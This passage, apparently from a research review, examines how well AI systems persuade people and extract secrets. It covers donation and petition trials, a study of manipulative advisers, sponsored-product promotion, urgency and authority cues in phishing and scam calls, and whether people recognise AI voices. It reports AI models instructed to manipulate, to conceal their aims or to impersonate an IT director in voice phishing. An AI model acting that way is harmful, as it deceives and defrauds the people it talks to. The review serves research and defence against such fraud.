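There is good evidence that the AI raised more than the canvassers, but the claim that it was about three times as effective is less secure. In the June version, the AI raised giving by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral chat and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a ratio of 2.7. The abstract of the November revision puts the ratio at more than three. But the interval for the canvassers in June ran from 0 to 12.8 pence, so the ratio could be almost anything above one. With the AI's effect at 17.2 pence, the ratio would be 1.4 if the canvassers' true effect was 12 pence and more than eight if it was 2 pence.

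It is also unclear why the AI raised more, because the researchers tested the limit on speed and length only on opinions. Donors and non-donors rated their partners on seven possible routes to giving, and the AI scored higher on all seven, including six it had not been told to use. Its largest lead was in helping people form a definite plan to give. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so those who had warmed to the cause may have rated everything about their partner more highly.

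About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and found no detectable lasting effect on how much they gave. This matters less to a fraudster, who needs only one payment, than to a charity that wants regular donors.

### Opinions and signatures in the same trial

The donation experiment doesn't show whether people gave because the AI had changed their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two trials with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to get each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Signing meant agreeing to receive updates and disclosing a real name and email address, though to a genuine organisation.

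Conversations with the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first trial, people also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the second trial.

Opinions and actions both moved, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first trial, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, these estimates are very imprecise. An approximate 95 per cent interval for a correlation *r* across *n* points is

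tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

This gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first trial and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The trials therefore found no sign of a link but can't rule out a fairly strong one.

Two other results are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. First, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could combine all the strategies. Second, opinions changed among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did.

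An agent can therefore get people to act without changing their minds, by prompting them to do something they already favour. A caller who claims to be protecting someone's bank account may succeed in the same way, because the person already wants the account to be safe. The result is also evidence against explaining donations by the number of facts alone. Facts about what a gift achieves may work differently from facts about an issue, but presenting them was only one of eight strategies that all increased signing.

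*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports effects on both beliefs and actions. The table gives odds ratios comparing people who talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them with a control group. The money outcomes included making donations in the public policy conversations and investing a bonus in the finance conversations.

| Subject | Strengthened a belief | Reversed a belief | Did something with money |
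|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The difference between the effects on belief and on money is clearest in finance. If 30 per cent of the control group had strengthened their belief and 30 per cent had invested, these ratios would mean that 67 per cent of people with the manipulative adviser strengthened their belief but only 39 per cent invested. For public policy and health, the effect on whether people committed money could be zero. People seem more willing to agree with a manipulative adviser than to commit money on its advice, even when the money is a bonus.

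### Choosing, buying and repaying

AI can have a large effect on which product shoppers choose, a decision in which they have little to lose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so those books were no better on average than the others.

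People chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time when they used a search engine that listed such books near the top, and 26.8 per cent of the time when they used a chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally. When the chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, people chose one 61.2 per cent of the time. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Manipulative shopping advice had a similarly strong influence on which products people said they preferred.

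Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The chatbot changed which book people picked, but its users didn't value their books measurably more or less than search engine users did. This doesn't rule out AI getting people to spend money, because the chatbot was promoting particular books and had no instructions to persuade anyone to turn down the dollar.

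Trials with real shoppers have found more modest effects. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested AI in several parts of a large online retailer's business. The effects on sales ranged from no detectable increase to a rise of 16.3 per cent. More visitors bought something, but they didn't spend much more each. The researchers attribute the increases to AI making products easier to find and understand, which can raise sales without pushing anyone to buy something they don't want.

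*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. An AI sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent compared with no agent. On 20 sites with human sales staff, 11.26 per cent of visitors who chatted with the agent went on to buy, book or enquire seriously, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who chatted with a person. Each conversation with the agent cost 1.8 per cent as much as one with a person. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent, so the figures need independent confirmation. If confirmed, they support the view that AI's advantage is its lower cost.

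Debt collectors ask much more of people, and AI has done worse in this role. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to make late loan repayments. Handing the calls to humans six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

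This result is important counter-evidence because the borrowers had to pay their own money. It also fits the prediction that AI loses some of its advantage on the phone. But the calls predate the voice systems of 2026, and borrowers who can't pay may resist any caller, so we can't tell from this result how well a current AI would do.

### Pennies and passwords

The donation experiment offers only weak evidence about passwords. Participants could lose at most £1 of study money, whereas a stolen password can cost its owner or an employer far more. The request was also small compared with real fundraising, since AppcoUK's real donors had given Save the Children about £36.50 each on average.

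People asked for a donation and people asked for a password also have different reasons to refuse. Those giving to a well-known charity had little need to check who was asking. An employee asked for a password mainly needs to know who is calling, and a cautious one should refuse even a friendly, well-informed stranger. People can also choose to give only part of a pound, whereas a thief needs the whole password, so an agent that nudges many people a little may raise more for a charity without obtaining any extra passwords.

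In the experiment, an AI persuaded strangers in a short conversation to give up money they could have kept, and it did so better than professional fundraisers. Together with the signed petitions and the apps that people installed for an AI texting partner, this is strong evidence that AI persuasion affects what people do as well as their survey answers. All of these requests were small and seemed legitimate. The same skills may help a fraudster who can make a request for a password seem equally small and legitimate, but none of these trials tested that.

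## How urgency and authority change the answer

Fraudulent callers often rush people and claim authority over them. Nobody did either to the people who signed petitions or gave away part of a bonus.

### Why the cues might work

The usual explanation for urgency has three steps:

1. A person who gets an unexpected request can check it, for example by ringing the supposed sender back or asking a colleague.
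2. Checking takes time, and an urgency cue makes time seem expensive.
3. The person therefore decides on what is in front of them, all of which the fraudster chose.

A live call adds its own pressure because the caller is waiting for an answer. *Can You Tell It's AI?* makes this point about voice scams in general.

Authority gives people a reason not to check a request. An employee may think that the IT department is entitled to ask about accounts, or that a junior person shouldn't question a director. This can work even when the employee has plenty of time to check.

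Psychologists often explain the effects of urgency and authority by distinguishing careful from quick thinking. *Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion* (Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this explanation, the elaboration likelihood model. People who are motivated and able to think hard weigh the arguments (the central route). Otherwise they rely on surface features, such as how attractive the speaker is (the peripheral route). On this account, urgency pushes people towards quick thinking, and authority is one of the features that quick thinkers rely on, so the two should be more effective together than separately.

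Many phishing studies instead start from Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence. Muhanad, Supti and colleagues, in *Does Security Attitude Really Predict Susceptibility to Persuasion Tactics in Social Engineering*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- **Authority:** people follow the advice of experts.
- **Scarcity:** people act when something is limited or about to run out.
- **Social proof:** people who are unsure do what others do.
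- **Reciprocity:** people feel obliged to return favours.
- **Commitment and consistency:** people try to act in line with what they have already agreed to.
- **Liking:** people go along with those they like.

Researchers usually classify urgency as a form of scarcity, not as a separate principle of persuasion. If it works as scarcity does, a deadline should make people more likely to comply only when they want the thing that is about to disappear, whereas it should help almost any request if urgency works by leaving people less time to check.

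A rough formula shows how a cue could also backfire. Let *w* be the share of people willing to comply unless a check exposes the fraud, *c* the share who check, and *d* the chance that a check exposes it. If checking is equally common among the willing and the unwilling, then

compliance = *w* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

With invented values of *w* = 0.6, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8, 36 per cent of people comply. An urgency cue that halves the amount of checking raises this to 48 per cent. But if the cue also makes some people suspicious and lowers *w* to 0.4, compliance falls to 32 per cent, below the original 36 per cent. If hardly anyone would have checked anyway, reducing checking barely raises compliance.

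### The missing AI experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied urgency or authority in an AI conversation while keeping the request the same. ViKing's three personas differed in rank, story and the secret they wanted, and the scams in the 4,100-person voice survey also differed in several ways. Some of the manipulative advisers in earlier experiments could use false urgency, but only as one of several tactics.

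The closest test, *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), varied chatbots' tone. It had 360 people talk about charitable giving with one of eight chatbots, each worded to be optimistic or pessimistic, emotional or rational, and authoritative or submissive. The researchers had predicted that the authoritative chatbots would do better, but a chatbot's overall personality made no detectable difference to people's decisions about donating. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, yet tended to give more after talking to them.

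About 180 people encountered each tone. If half of them donated, the margin of error for the difference in donation rates between tones would be about 10 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A chatbot can also sound confident without claiming a position such as doctor or director, and fraudsters rely on that claim.

The political petition trials by Hackenburg and colleagues had a more suitable design, because the AI made the same request using one of eight strategies. None of the eight was urgency or authority. The closest to Cialdini's list was "commitment escalation", which raised signing by 20.6 percentage points. The strategies' effects differed so little that the researchers suggest getting people into the conversation may matter more than the choice of technique. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested conformity, which is also related to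 Cialdini's principles, in AI dialogues with 480 people.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used a language model to label the persuasion strategies in roughly 10,600 turns from old transcripts of conversations about charity donations. The model found urgency in 17 turns and authority in 7, far too few to show how either affects people's responses. Appeals to the charity's credibility were much more common, at 683 turns.

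A proper experiment would be affordable. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 30 to 40 per cent, researchers need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

people in each group. If a quarter of participants met neither cue, a quarter met urgency, a quarter authority and a quarter both, then about 700 people would be enough to test each cue. Finding out whether the cues strengthen each other, by the same 10 points, would take around four times as many. The harder problem is control. An agent improvises, so it may slip a deadline into a conversation that was supposed to have none. Researchers would have to fix the sentence that carries the cue and read the transcripts for strays.

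### Who the caller claims to be

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence comes from messages that people wrote. Tu and colleagues ran the best field test of how a caller's identity affects people's responses, using recorded calls at Arizona State University in 2017. The table shows seven of their ten versions, all in the same kind of synthetic male voice. As before, "tricked" leaves out people who entered a digit but later said the call hadn't convinced them.

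| Supposed caller | Story | Number shown | Tricked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | Lawsuit | Washington | 2 of 300 (0.7%) |
| Tax authority | Unclaimed refund | Washington | 1 of 300 (0.3%) |
| Tax authority | Lawsuit | Local | 6 of 300 (2.0%) |
| Tax authority | Lawsuit | Toll-free | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
| University pay office | Pay needs tax details | Local | 21 of 300 (7.0%) |
| University pay office | Bonus | Local | 18 of 300 (6.0%) |
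| University pay office | Pay needs tax details | Local, with office name | 31 of 300 (10.3%) |

For their main comparison, the researchers combined the two tax stories from a Washington number, which tricked 3 of 600 people (0.5 per cent), and the two pay office stories without a name on the screen, which tricked 39 of 600 (6.5 per cent). The gap is far too large to be chance, but some of it could be due to the area code, which changed along with the caller. When both stories came from a local number, the lawsuit tricked 2 per cent and the pay story 7 per cent. The area code therefore can't explain the whole effect, since a gap of 5 points remains, with an interval from about 2 to 8.

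People were more likely to respond to calls supposedly from the pay office than to calls supposedly from the tax authority, and those who responded were more likely to be tricked. Each group had 600 phones. In the pay office group, 98 people pressed 1 to hear more, and the calls tricked 40 per cent of them. In the tax authority group, 21 people pressed 1, and the calls tricked 14 per cent of them.

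The pay office seems to have worked better than the tax authority because it had a believable connection to the person's own job, even though a tax authority has more power and can take people to court. A pay office has an ordinary reason to ring a member of staff about tax details. In ten of the recorded explanations, people who weren't convinced said the tax authority wouldn't make a call like this. Tu and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which women telephoned 50 of their own colleagues and got online banking credentials from 32 per cent. The employees knew the callers, who were not posing as anyone senior.

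It made little difference whether a story used fear or reward. Fear tricked 23 of 600 people and reward tricked 19 of 600, a gap of 0.7 percentage points with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.7. The experiment can't show the effect of urgency, because all four scripts began with "This is an urgent notice!" and demanded immediate action. It does show that equally urgent messages can have very different results.

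According to the paper's abstract, spoofed caller ID was the key factor, but the evidence for that is mixed. The toll-free number did significantly better than the Washington one, but showing the office's name on the screen raised the rate only from 7.0 to 10.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

One version of the call tricked a tenth of the people called, even though it was a recording. This supports the view that cheap calls are dangerous even if they are not more persuasive, at least when the caller chooses the right identity to impersonate.

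### The same email with and without a cue

Email experiments can change one cue at a time. Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023), in *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, asked 271 people in the UK to imagine they were Christie, an employee of a technology supplier, and say whether they would respond to each of 30 emails. The emails covered five subjects, with six versions of each. The table leaves out the two versions that mentioned a limited quantity of something desirable.

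| Subject | No cue | Urgency | Authority | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference invitation | 24.4% | 38.0% | 69.7% | 46.1% |
| Invoice | 83.0% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 85.6% |
| Losing access to files or an account | 36.9% | 41.0% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Errors in pay or leave | 51.3% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Survey | 46.9% | 25.1% | 69.0% | 40.5% |
| Average | 48.5% | 53.8% | 67.5% | 58.6% |

On average, authority raised the response rate by 19 points and urgency raised it by 5. The average for urgency is nearly meaningless, however, because it combines a 26-point rise for the pay email with a 22-point fall for the survey. Authority never lowered the rate, but barely changed it for lost access or for invoices, which most people would have responded to anyway.

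Urgency and authority didn't strengthen each other either. Adding urgency to authority cut responses to the conference invitation from 69.7 to 46.1 per cent and to the survey from 69.0 to 40.5 per cent. That counts against the simple prediction that people respond more when cues prompt them to think quickly.

The prediction might fail here because participants had no time limit and the emails showed no sender's address or working link to check, so urgency could not have kept them from checking. It could only affect responses through what it suggested about the message. People seem to have welcomed a deadline for fixing their pay and resented or distrusted one for filling in a survey, which fits the scarcity account better than the time account. But the researchers used only one email for each combination, so an awkward phrase in the urgent survey email could have caused part of the drop.

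Real time pressure may act differently from urgent words. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Jones (2016) found that a time limit or a second verbal task can make people worse at judging whether emails are legitimate. Worse judgement doesn't always mean more compliance, since a hurried person can also reject a genuine email. *Persuasion under pressure* (Auton and Sturman, 2025) considers persuasion principles and time constraints together, which is necessary to test how urgent wording works. If it works by making people hurry, it should have little extra effect on those who are already hurrying, but if it works by making an offer look scarce, it should still have some.

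### How much depends on the neutral version

Abuelezz and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a request to install software, surveying 329 people from the Arab Gulf states and 322 from the UK. They first warned participants that their personal information might be used for undeclared reasons. Participants then read twelve descriptions of a software developer in a social media group who wanted volunteers to try his app. Each of Cialdini's principles was present in one description and absent from another. Participants rated, on a six-point scale, how likely they were to install the app.

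| | Authority present | Authority absent | Scarcity present | Scarcity absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf participants | 4.51 | 2.77 | 4.29 | 4.14 |
| UK participants | 3.76 | 2.22 | 3.65 | 3.46 |

Authority raised willingness to install the app by about 1.7 points in the Gulf and 1.5 in the UK, while scarcity raised it by less than 0.2. But people were almost as willing to install the app when scarcity was present as when authority was. The effects differ mainly because people were much less willing to install it without authority than without scarcity. Among the Gulf participants, this accounts for about 1.4 of the 1.6 points between the two effects.

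The researchers tried to make those versions neutral, but at least some weren't. The version without liking, for example, described a man with a serious expression who hardly responded even to people who had praised his posts. If the version without authority also gave people a reason for doubt, the study measured the harm of looking unqualified along with the benefit of looking qualified. Participants also read all twelve descriptions, which may have drawn their attention to the differences between them.

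Muhanad and colleagues seem to report the same survey. They found that people who cared more about security were, if anything, slightly more swayed by the cues, and suggest that such people may be overconfident.

### Larger studies, weaker comparisons

The biggest study of email cues is a joint project of NIST and Walmart. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees and tested 26 cues of five types. Overall, 7.22 per cent of employees clicked and 16.81 per cent reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey showed no difference in clicking between the types of cue.

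The 50,000 figure makes this evidence against an effect of urgency and authority look stronger than it is. Nearly 3,000 people answered the survey. If they were spread evenly over the five types and clicked at the overall rate of 7%, the margin of error for a difference between two types would be about 3 percentage points. NIST's Phish Scale also counts typos and other giveaways as cues. Comparing whole types can hide the effect of one cue within a type.

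Lawall (2025), in *Quantifying Persuasion*, did find differences. In a regression on 300 phishing samples from ten kinds of attack, liking and authority were the best predictors of whether an attack compromised its targets. Scarcity was the most common tactic but didn't predict success. This agrees with the two surveys in which authority beat scarcity. But a regression on existing attacks can't show that authority caused the success, because attackers who imitate a particular manager may also do better research and choose better targets.

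Workplace tests have produced conflicting results on whether urgency or authority has more effect. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, summarise a test by Williams and colleagues in which authority had more effect. Raywood-Burke and colleagues cite one by De Bona and Paci in which urgency did.

### Why the findings conflict

The effect of urgency depends partly on relevance, because a deadline matters only to people who have a stake in it. In the field tests that Hydari and colleagues summarise, 37.3 per cent of people responded to a threat to course registration, compared with 13.3 per cent on average. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, report that 15.0 per cent of people clicked when emails were rated hard on the Phish Scale, which partly measures relevance, and 7.0 per cent when they were rated easy. Two studies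 with equally urgent wording can therefore get opposite results if one uses messages about wages and the other about a questionnaire.

Real emails also combine cues. Muhanad and colleagues cite an analysis of 207 phishing emails in which 96.1 per cent used authority and 41.1 per cent used scarcity, so at least 37 per cent used both. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) found authority in only 116 of 200 emails and scarcity in 68. The difference may come from the emails themselves or from how they were coded, since "Your bank will close your account tonight" could count as authority, scarcity, urgency or all three.

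In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan*, Bukhsh, Daneva and van Sinderen (2025) asked 164 people to sort 43 emails into phishing and legitimate. People mistook phishing emails for genuine ones 69.5 per cent of the time when the emails contained urgency cues and 52.9 per cent when they didn't. For authority cues, the figures were 69.3 per cent with them and 62.9 per cent without. The researchers conclude that urgency had the strongest effect of the features they examined.

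The researchers' counts imply that 23 of the 28 phishing emails contained urgency and 16 contained authority, so at least 11 contained both. The urgency result depends on only five emails that lacked urgency. If two of those five were clumsy fakes, they could have produced much of the gap. The researchers also relied on Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of results, not their averages, and can't make up for such a small group.

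Finally, people can learn to treat a cue as a warning. This seems to have happened with the tax authority in the Arizona calls, because of years of publicity about tax scams. Similarly, Bukhsh and colleagues found that people were slightly less likely to believe phishing emails that claimed to come from government bodies, and they suggest public awareness campaigns as a reason. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) reports that authority combined with scarcity was the most likely to arouse suspicion in De Bona and Paci's test. Training staff to distrust urgent messages could have the same effect, which would make urgency less effective in well-trained companies than elsewhere. This is a plausible explanation for the survey email, but Raywood-Burke and colleagues didn't test it.

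People also differ in their susceptibility to persuasion. Hydari and colleagues followed 19,341 university employees through 17 simulated phishing campaigns and found that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by more when the two shared persuasion cues, which suggests that people are vulnerable to particular cues. But *On People's Susceptibility to Persuasive Techniques* (2025) found that people who gave in to one technique tended to give in to the others, and concludes that the person may matter more than the technique. The studies may disagree because the first measured clicks and the second used scenarios.

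### One comparison, two opposite conclusions

The emails to Christie can show how badly a comparison misleads when both the type of request and its urgency vary. Suppose a company sends half its staff an urgent invoice and the other half a survey with no deadline, and the response rates match those in the experiment, at 87.5 per cent for the invoice and 46.9 per cent for the survey. If the company attributed the whole 40.6-point difference to urgency, it would be ignoring any effect of sending an invoice rather than a survey.

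With the other versions available, the gap can be split into an effect of urgency and an effect of subject. One way is to go through the invoice without urgency, which got 83.0 per cent:

(87.5 − 83.0) + (83.0 − 46.9) = 4.5 + 36.1 = 40.6

Here urgency added 4.5 points, and the other 36.1 came from changing the subject. The other way is to go through the urgent survey, which got 25.1 per cent:

(25.1 − 46.9) + (87.5 − 25.1) = −21.8 + 62.4 = 40.6

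By this calculation, urgency lowered the response by 21.8 points, and the change of subject raised it by more than that. Both calculations are correct, so the company can't learn from its two emails whether urgency helps a little or does a lot of harm, even if it sends them to a million people.

ViKing's results can't separate the effect of urgency from that of authority, because nobody made comparison calls that changed only one of them. To measure how much urgency helped when ViKing posed as the head of a partner firm, researchers would need to have the same persona ask for the same phone number without any time pressure.

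## Whether recognising an AI protects people

An employee who gives a password to an AI posing as an IT director might have refused if they had realised it was an AI. Recognition can protect people in general only if they can tell an AI from a human and those who can tell comply less.

### Separating ability from suspicion

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether people can hear a difference. A listener who calls every voice an AI catches every AI without having heard anything useful. Signal detection theory gets around this with two rates. The hit rate is the share of AI voices that people call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human voices that they call AI. The measure of ability, d′ ("d prime"), is

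d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. Someone who can't hear any difference has a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are. A listener with 84 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms has a d′ of about 1, and so does one with 50 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms. Both are equally good at hearing the difference, but the first is more inclined to suspect an AI.

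Listeners in the 4,100-person survey mostly suspected an AI, even when the voice was human. If all their wrong answers about human voices were "AI", their d′ (a measure of how well they could tell AI voices from human ones) was between about −0.2 and 0.4, which is close to guessing.

### Sixteen scam clips

*Can You Tell It's AI?* describes a smaller test that used only scam calls. Its 22 American participants heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each the opening of a call from a supposed bank, tax office, lottery or game show. Human speakers and AI voices read the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently. Participants could answer "AI", "human" or "uncertain", and they got 132 of 352 answers right (37.5 per cent), which the researchers call worse than random guessing. The researchers also report a d′ (a measure of how well listeners told the two kinds of voice apart) of about zero.

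These two results seem to conflict. If people had got 37.5 per cent of each kind of clip right and given the opposite answer for the rest, d′ would have been

z(0.375) − z(0.625) = −0.32 − 0.32 = −0.64

The score is probably that low because the researchers counted "uncertain" as wrong. Otherwise, it would mean people could hear a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When d′ is zero, people call AI clips and human clips "AI" equally often, and accuracy is (1 − *u*)/2, where *u* is the share of "uncertain" answers about human clips. An accuracy of 37.5 per cent would then mean a *u* of 25 per cent. This is consistent with the published figures for each clip, though a d′ slightly below zero would fit them more easily.

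Those figures also imply that between about 40 and 70 of the 352 answers were "uncertain", so people got roughly 42 to 47 per cent of their definite answers right. With so few listeners and clips, that is too close to half to show they did worse than guessing. They still performed poorly, and many were confident in their wrong answers.

Participants took pauses, breathing and "um" as signs of a human, and a smooth or flat delivery as a sign of AI, but the scripts for the human and AI voices included the same "ums". Urgency may also have made the AI voices seem more human. The most common answer was "human" for all four urgent AI clips but for only two of the four calm ones, though four clips of each kind are too few to be sure.

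### Real voices under suspicion

A much larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), found that people can hear some difference between real and synthetic voices. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game in which about half the clips were real and the rest came from 138 voice systems. Players were right 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent in a 2021 version of the game. Most of the drop came from players mistaking real voices for fakes more often.

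| | Fake voices called fake | Real voices called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| 2026, fakes from commercial systems only | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.65 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The d′ values, calculated here from their percentages, suggest that people have also become worse at hearing the flaws. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, about 80 per cent at the 2026 false-alarm rate, but they caught 71 per cent.

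The comparison between years is imperfect because the clips changed. The 2026 game included newer voice systems and at least some new real recordings, so players may have doubted some recordings because of their sound quality. The players were also volunteers who found out after every clip whether they had been right, which a caller would not tell them. Accuracy was 67.0 per cent in the first five rounds and 71.0 per cent among people who had played more than 15.

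Even a d′ of 0.65 helps little when most callers are human. If 100 of every 2,000 unexpected calls came from AI agents with commercial voices, and people responded as they did in the game, they would suspect an AI in about 61 of the AI calls and 682 of the human ones. Only 8 per cent of the suspected calls would come from AI agents. Some of the others might be from a bank trying to warn them about a theft.

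### The same argument from a human or an AI

Testing the second claim requires experiments that randomly vary whether people believe they are dealing with an AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. On average, the messages moved support by 9.7 points out of 100. They were about 1 point less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label (interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more), although 92 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it.

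Two experiments with live chatbots gave conflicting results on whether the same holds in conversation. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. They told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no detectable difference. However, "expert" didn't explicitly mean a human, and 21 per cent of that group suspected they were talking to an AI.

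Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design with 554 people who held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19. Confidence in the belief fell by 7 points among people told they were talking to an AI and by 13 among those told it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People thought the supposed human was more neutral, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI, because arguing with one carries less risk of losing face.

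That gap is less certain than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and the paper's statistics imply that 182 remained in that group. If those 87 had responded like the people with the AI label, the average fall for everyone told "human" would have been

(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 7.1) / 269 ≈ 11 points

The gap would then be about 4 points instead of 6. If the 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, it would be under 2. An exclusion like this makes sense for studying what happens to people who are fooled, but they may also be easier to persuade.

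Recognising an AI therefore seems to make its arguments less persuasive by between nothing and about half. This makes sense because the quality of an argument about vaccines doesn't depend on who makes it. The source matters more for pictures. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, presumably because a photograph is better evidence than a generated image.

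If a voice claims to be the listener's sister, recognising it as an AI exposes the lie. But a fraudster can choose a role that a real company might give to an AI. One participant in the 16-clip study decided that a voice was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services". Recognising the AI doesn't make the call less believable to someone who thinks that way.

Participants in these experiments were not asked for secrets. Most of the people who gave a secret to ViKing later said they had suspected early in the call that they were talking to a machine. The King's College participants knew from the start that they were giving personal details to chatbots.

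### What the AI is trying to do

In many chats, a label gives people no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the same notice with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and its orders to conceal its aim.

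| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The study was large enough to rule out the label changing persuasion by more than 3.7 points either way. But 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group, including those given no label, said they had talked to an AI. The result is good evidence that labelling an obvious chatbot has little effect on how persuasive it is, but not evidence about labelling an AI that people would otherwise mistake for a person.

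The instructions roughly halved the effect, and people who saw them argued back more in their own minds. But *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that telling people an AI would try to change their belief in a conspiracy theory did not detectably reduce persuasion. It estimates at least a 97 per cent chance that half or more of the effect remained.

The two warnings differed in content. People in the British study already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so the most damaging news may have been that it had been instructed to hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't confirm this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people led to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it less persuasive. An open attempt to persuade with facts may bother people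 less than a hidden or partisan one.

A warning can lower people's trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot took their side. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw those warnings were still about as sure they had been in the right, and no readier to apologise or make amends. The researchers suggest that the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how understood they felt.

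### When people can hang up

Disclosure has had clearer effects on business calls, where people can hang up. The best-known result comes from *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment published in 2019, in which chatbots or human workers made scripted sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers, but telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 per cent and made calls much shorter.

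A more recently published experiment found a far smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, report that when an automated dispatcher called 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the response rate by about 11 per cent. A driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than a customer who gets a sales call, so the difference between the two results doesn't establish that people have grown used to AI callers. In Tannenbaum's trial on 100 websites, the sales agents introduced themselves as AI and still raised revenue, but no group dealt with an undisclosed agent, so the trial can't show how disclosure affected revenue.

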